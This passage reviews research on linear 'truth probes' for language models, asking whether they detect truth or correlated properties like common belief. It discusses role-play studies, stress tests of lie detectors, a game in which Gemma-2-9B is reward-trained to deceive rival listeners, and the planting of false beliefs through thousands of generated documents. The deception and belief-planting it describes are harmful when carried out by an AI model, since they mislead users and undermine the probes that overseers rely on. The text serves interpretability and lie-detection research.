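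Common belief is one of the easier properties to rule out, because the statement about Sydney has an undisputed label that many people get wrong. Agreement with the source of the labels is much harder to rule out. In the cities dataset, "true" means in practice that GeoNames lists the city in that country, and a researcher who knew of an error in GeoNames would correct the label using another source. The statement about Caesar's teeth could separate truth from what anyone can check, but nobody can label it, and no model could have learned the answer.

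Wrong labels can make a probe for what textbooks say score better than a probe for truth. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann consider not clearly true. If the claim is labelled "true", the textbook probe matches the label, but the truth probe may not.

Training without labels doesn't solve the problem either. Contrast-consistent search requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to about 1. But the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. Any other property could replace common belief here, so consistency can't single out truth.

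Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection would apply even to a probe that predicted truth perfectly. If someone's uncle is always wrong about whether a stock will rise, reversing his advice gives accurate forecasts, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when he buys stocks. In the same way, a probe can turn a model's activations into accurate true-or-false predictions that the model never uses.

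### What a correlated feature can still show

Yetman's reply that a correlated feature still carries indirect information about truth also applies to common belief. If every probe failed, that would suggest that the activations carry no information about truth or the features that usually accompany it. Yetman also holds that a model represents something only if that information helps produce the model's behaviour, which researchers can test by changing the activations.

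This is a good defence of probing as a way to find information, but it doesn't show which property a probe has found. Marks and Tegmark's interventions don't show this either. They changed the model's answers about Spanish words, but a correct translation is also one that Spanish speakers accept and dictionaries list, so pushing the activations towards "true" or towards "generally accepted" could have the same effect.

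A successful probe on statements built from tables shows that a simple classifier can read information tied to factual correctness from the model's activations. That information may be truth or something closely correlated with it, such as common belief. The difference matters little when checking well-known facts, but a probe for common belief would fail on widespread misconceptions, where an independent check would be most useful.

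### Beliefs of past eras

One way to separate truth from belief is to use claims that people once accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues did this with 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, Thucydides and an invented Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. The truth probe, trained on Marks and Tegmark's data, gave three of the categories these scores:

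| Category | True today | Accepted in the character's era | Truth probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-true | Yes | Yes | +0.41 |
| Era-believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" | No | Yes | −1.10 |
| Era-false | No | No | −0.97 |

The era-believed statements scored slightly lower than the era-false ones, but they would have scored well above them if the probe tracked what people of the time believed. Sturgeon and colleagues then trained another probe to separate these two categories, with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction, which is as close to a right angle as two random directions would be. The model therefore seems to carry a signal for what an era accepted that is separate from what the truth probe detects.

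This rules out the possibility that the probe tracks past belief, but it could still track present belief. Few people today believe in the aether, so a probe for "commonly believed now" would produce the same pattern. The 95.2% may also partly reflect how the statements were written. The prompt for era-believed statements specified superseded theories and mainstream misconceptions, while the prompt for era-false ones specified a mix that included fabricated historical claims. A wording-only baseline would show how much this difference helps the probe.

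The main experiment tested whether the truth probe's scores change when the model plays the character. When given a prompt describing the character, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the identity in every test reply. At layer 56, the scores of era-believed statements then shifted 0.86 more toward "true" than those of era-false statements, and this difference was positive for all 15 characters. But it is a difference between two changes in score, and era-believed statements still scored close to era-false ones.

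Training on 300 answers written in character also had little effect. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, it raised the score of era-believed statements by 0.05, to 0.43. When challenged, the trained model defended these claims 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that were accepted in the era and are true today. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that such role-play changes what a model says much more than what it represents as true.

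Other kinds of training had larger effects. Open Character Training, a more intensive method, raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended 62% of the claims. Emergent misalignment raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and that model defended 56% of false claims across a wider range of topics. Emergent misalignment therefore had a larger effect on the probe score, but the model defended a smaller share of claims, although the two methods were tested on different statements.

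Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of truth, and they name two other possible confounders. First, era-believed statements are plausible falsehoods, while those in the probe's training data are simple. Second, they trained the probe on plain text but applied it to statements in chat format. In that format, the probe still separated true from false statements at layer 56 of the Llama model, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it fell to chance at layers 24 to 30.

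That is a problem for some of the supporting tests. In one, each character was evoked with 32 biographical facts instead of a description, and the gap between the two categories was 0.88. With facts about other characters, the gap was 0.67, so about three quarters of the effect didn't require the right character. The 0.88 matches the result reported for layer 30, where the probe doesn't work reliably in chat format. On Qwen 3 8B, by contrast, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

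### Falsehoods the model states itself

The statements in that study appeared in the user's message, so it's unclear whether the model would have made them itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests falsehoods that models do produce, using 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered about 1,500 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer.

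In these data, the prompt alone reveals which answers are false. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt and tested whether a probe could still tell them apart. Many of the eight existing probes failed, especially in this second test. Three further datasets set truth against a specific companion:

| Companion | How the dataset separates it from truth |
|---|---|
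| Likelihood | Worked examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more likely than a correct one. |
| A character's belief | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. |
| Compliance | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is "(13)" and the wrong one is "[11]". |

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three. This suggests that the training data caused many of the failures, since a simple probe can do better on the same models.

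However, the new tests do not separate truth from some other properties. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, and they discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so truth and the assistant's usual view have the same label throughout the role-play data. Common belief will usually match these labels too. For example, most people today reject a flat Earth.

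### When two labels always agree in training

When two properties share a label on every training example, a probe's failure can be easy to misread. Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone* and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but flip it for a rival.

| Listener | Secret bit | Truth label | Prescribed-answer label |
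|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on conversations with allies could be reading either the secret bit or the answer the model is supposed to give. With rivals, the two labels are exact opposites. Reversing every label turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. For any probe trained on allies and tested on rivals,

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

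Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game with rewards until it gave rivals the wrong value every time. A probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rivals at the final layer. By the identity, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so the low score may only mean that the probe detects that answer. The score does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

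Training probes on both kinds of conversation, labelled with the secret bit, fixes this problem. These mixed probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the same rival conversations. The earlier calculation for negation shows how this can happen, with the listener replacing "not".

However, a probe won't necessarily fail when the labels agree. Two other models learned to give every rival the same value whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. More validation on allies can't show whether a probe will fail. For one version of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, two probes, one from that version and one from another, were both 100% accurate on held-out allies but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on rivals.

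The remedy also has limits. The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, so the separated labels may not account for all of the improvement. They also needed labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving may not have. Since the prompt contains the bit, a probe may just be reading a copy of it.

To reduce that last concern, Jayabahu replaced the stated bit with one that Gemma-2-9B had to infer by comparing two quantities. Here the model was instructed rather than trained to deceive. A mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against direct copying. However, the model doesn't necessarily use a bit that a probe can read. In the reward-trained model, adding the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 tested answers truthful.

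Jayabahu doesn't show that aliasing caused the failures reported in other studies, but the argument suggests a direct test for table-built data. A table of capitals can supply pairs such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is the capital of Australia". If the table contains only countries whose capital most people get wrong, common belief is the opposite of truth in every row. The identity then applies, so a probe for common belief would have an AUROC near 0 for truth.

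If a probe trained on the cities dataset scored near 1 on these pairs, it could not be tracking common belief. A score near 0 would be harder to interpret. The probe might be tracking common belief, or it might be tracking word association, since Sydney is probably also more closely associated with Australia than Canberra is. The test would work only if the model knew the correct capitals, and it could not separate truth from agreement with reference works, because the two match in every row.

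### What a probe assumes when it tests planted facts

The difference between truth and properties that usually accompany it, such as common belief, also affects how to interpret probes that test whether training has changed a model's beliefs. To plant each false claim, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. They trained their truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and checked that it worked on Marks and Tegmark's statements. A planted claim passed their test only if the probe scored it as true and the original fact as false.

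They trained the probe on the edited model's activations, so they didn't have to assume that editing had left the truth direction unchanged. But the test still assumes that the probe detects what the model accepts as true. Thousands of documents that give 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes are also evidence that bakers believe this and that it appears in textbooks. A probe for common belief could therefore reverse its classifications too, even if the model represented the claim only as something that people generally say.

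Behavioural tests help because they show whether the claim affects the model's work on other tasks. For example, Slocum and colleagues asked the edited model to write code for a smart oven and checked whether it used the planted temperature. Such tests can't identify the representation either.

In a stricter probing test, they planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics with no planted claims. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 to find any direction that separated true claims from false ones, including the planted falsehoods. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but they missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

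A probe that detects a planted falsehood doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on how normal a text seemed. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected their style. If no direction separates a planted falsehood from true claims, no linear probe can tell them apart, whether it tracks truth, common belief or agreement with textbooks. But Slocum and colleagues searched only one layer of a small model, with 59 training topics at a time, so a larger search might still find such a direction.
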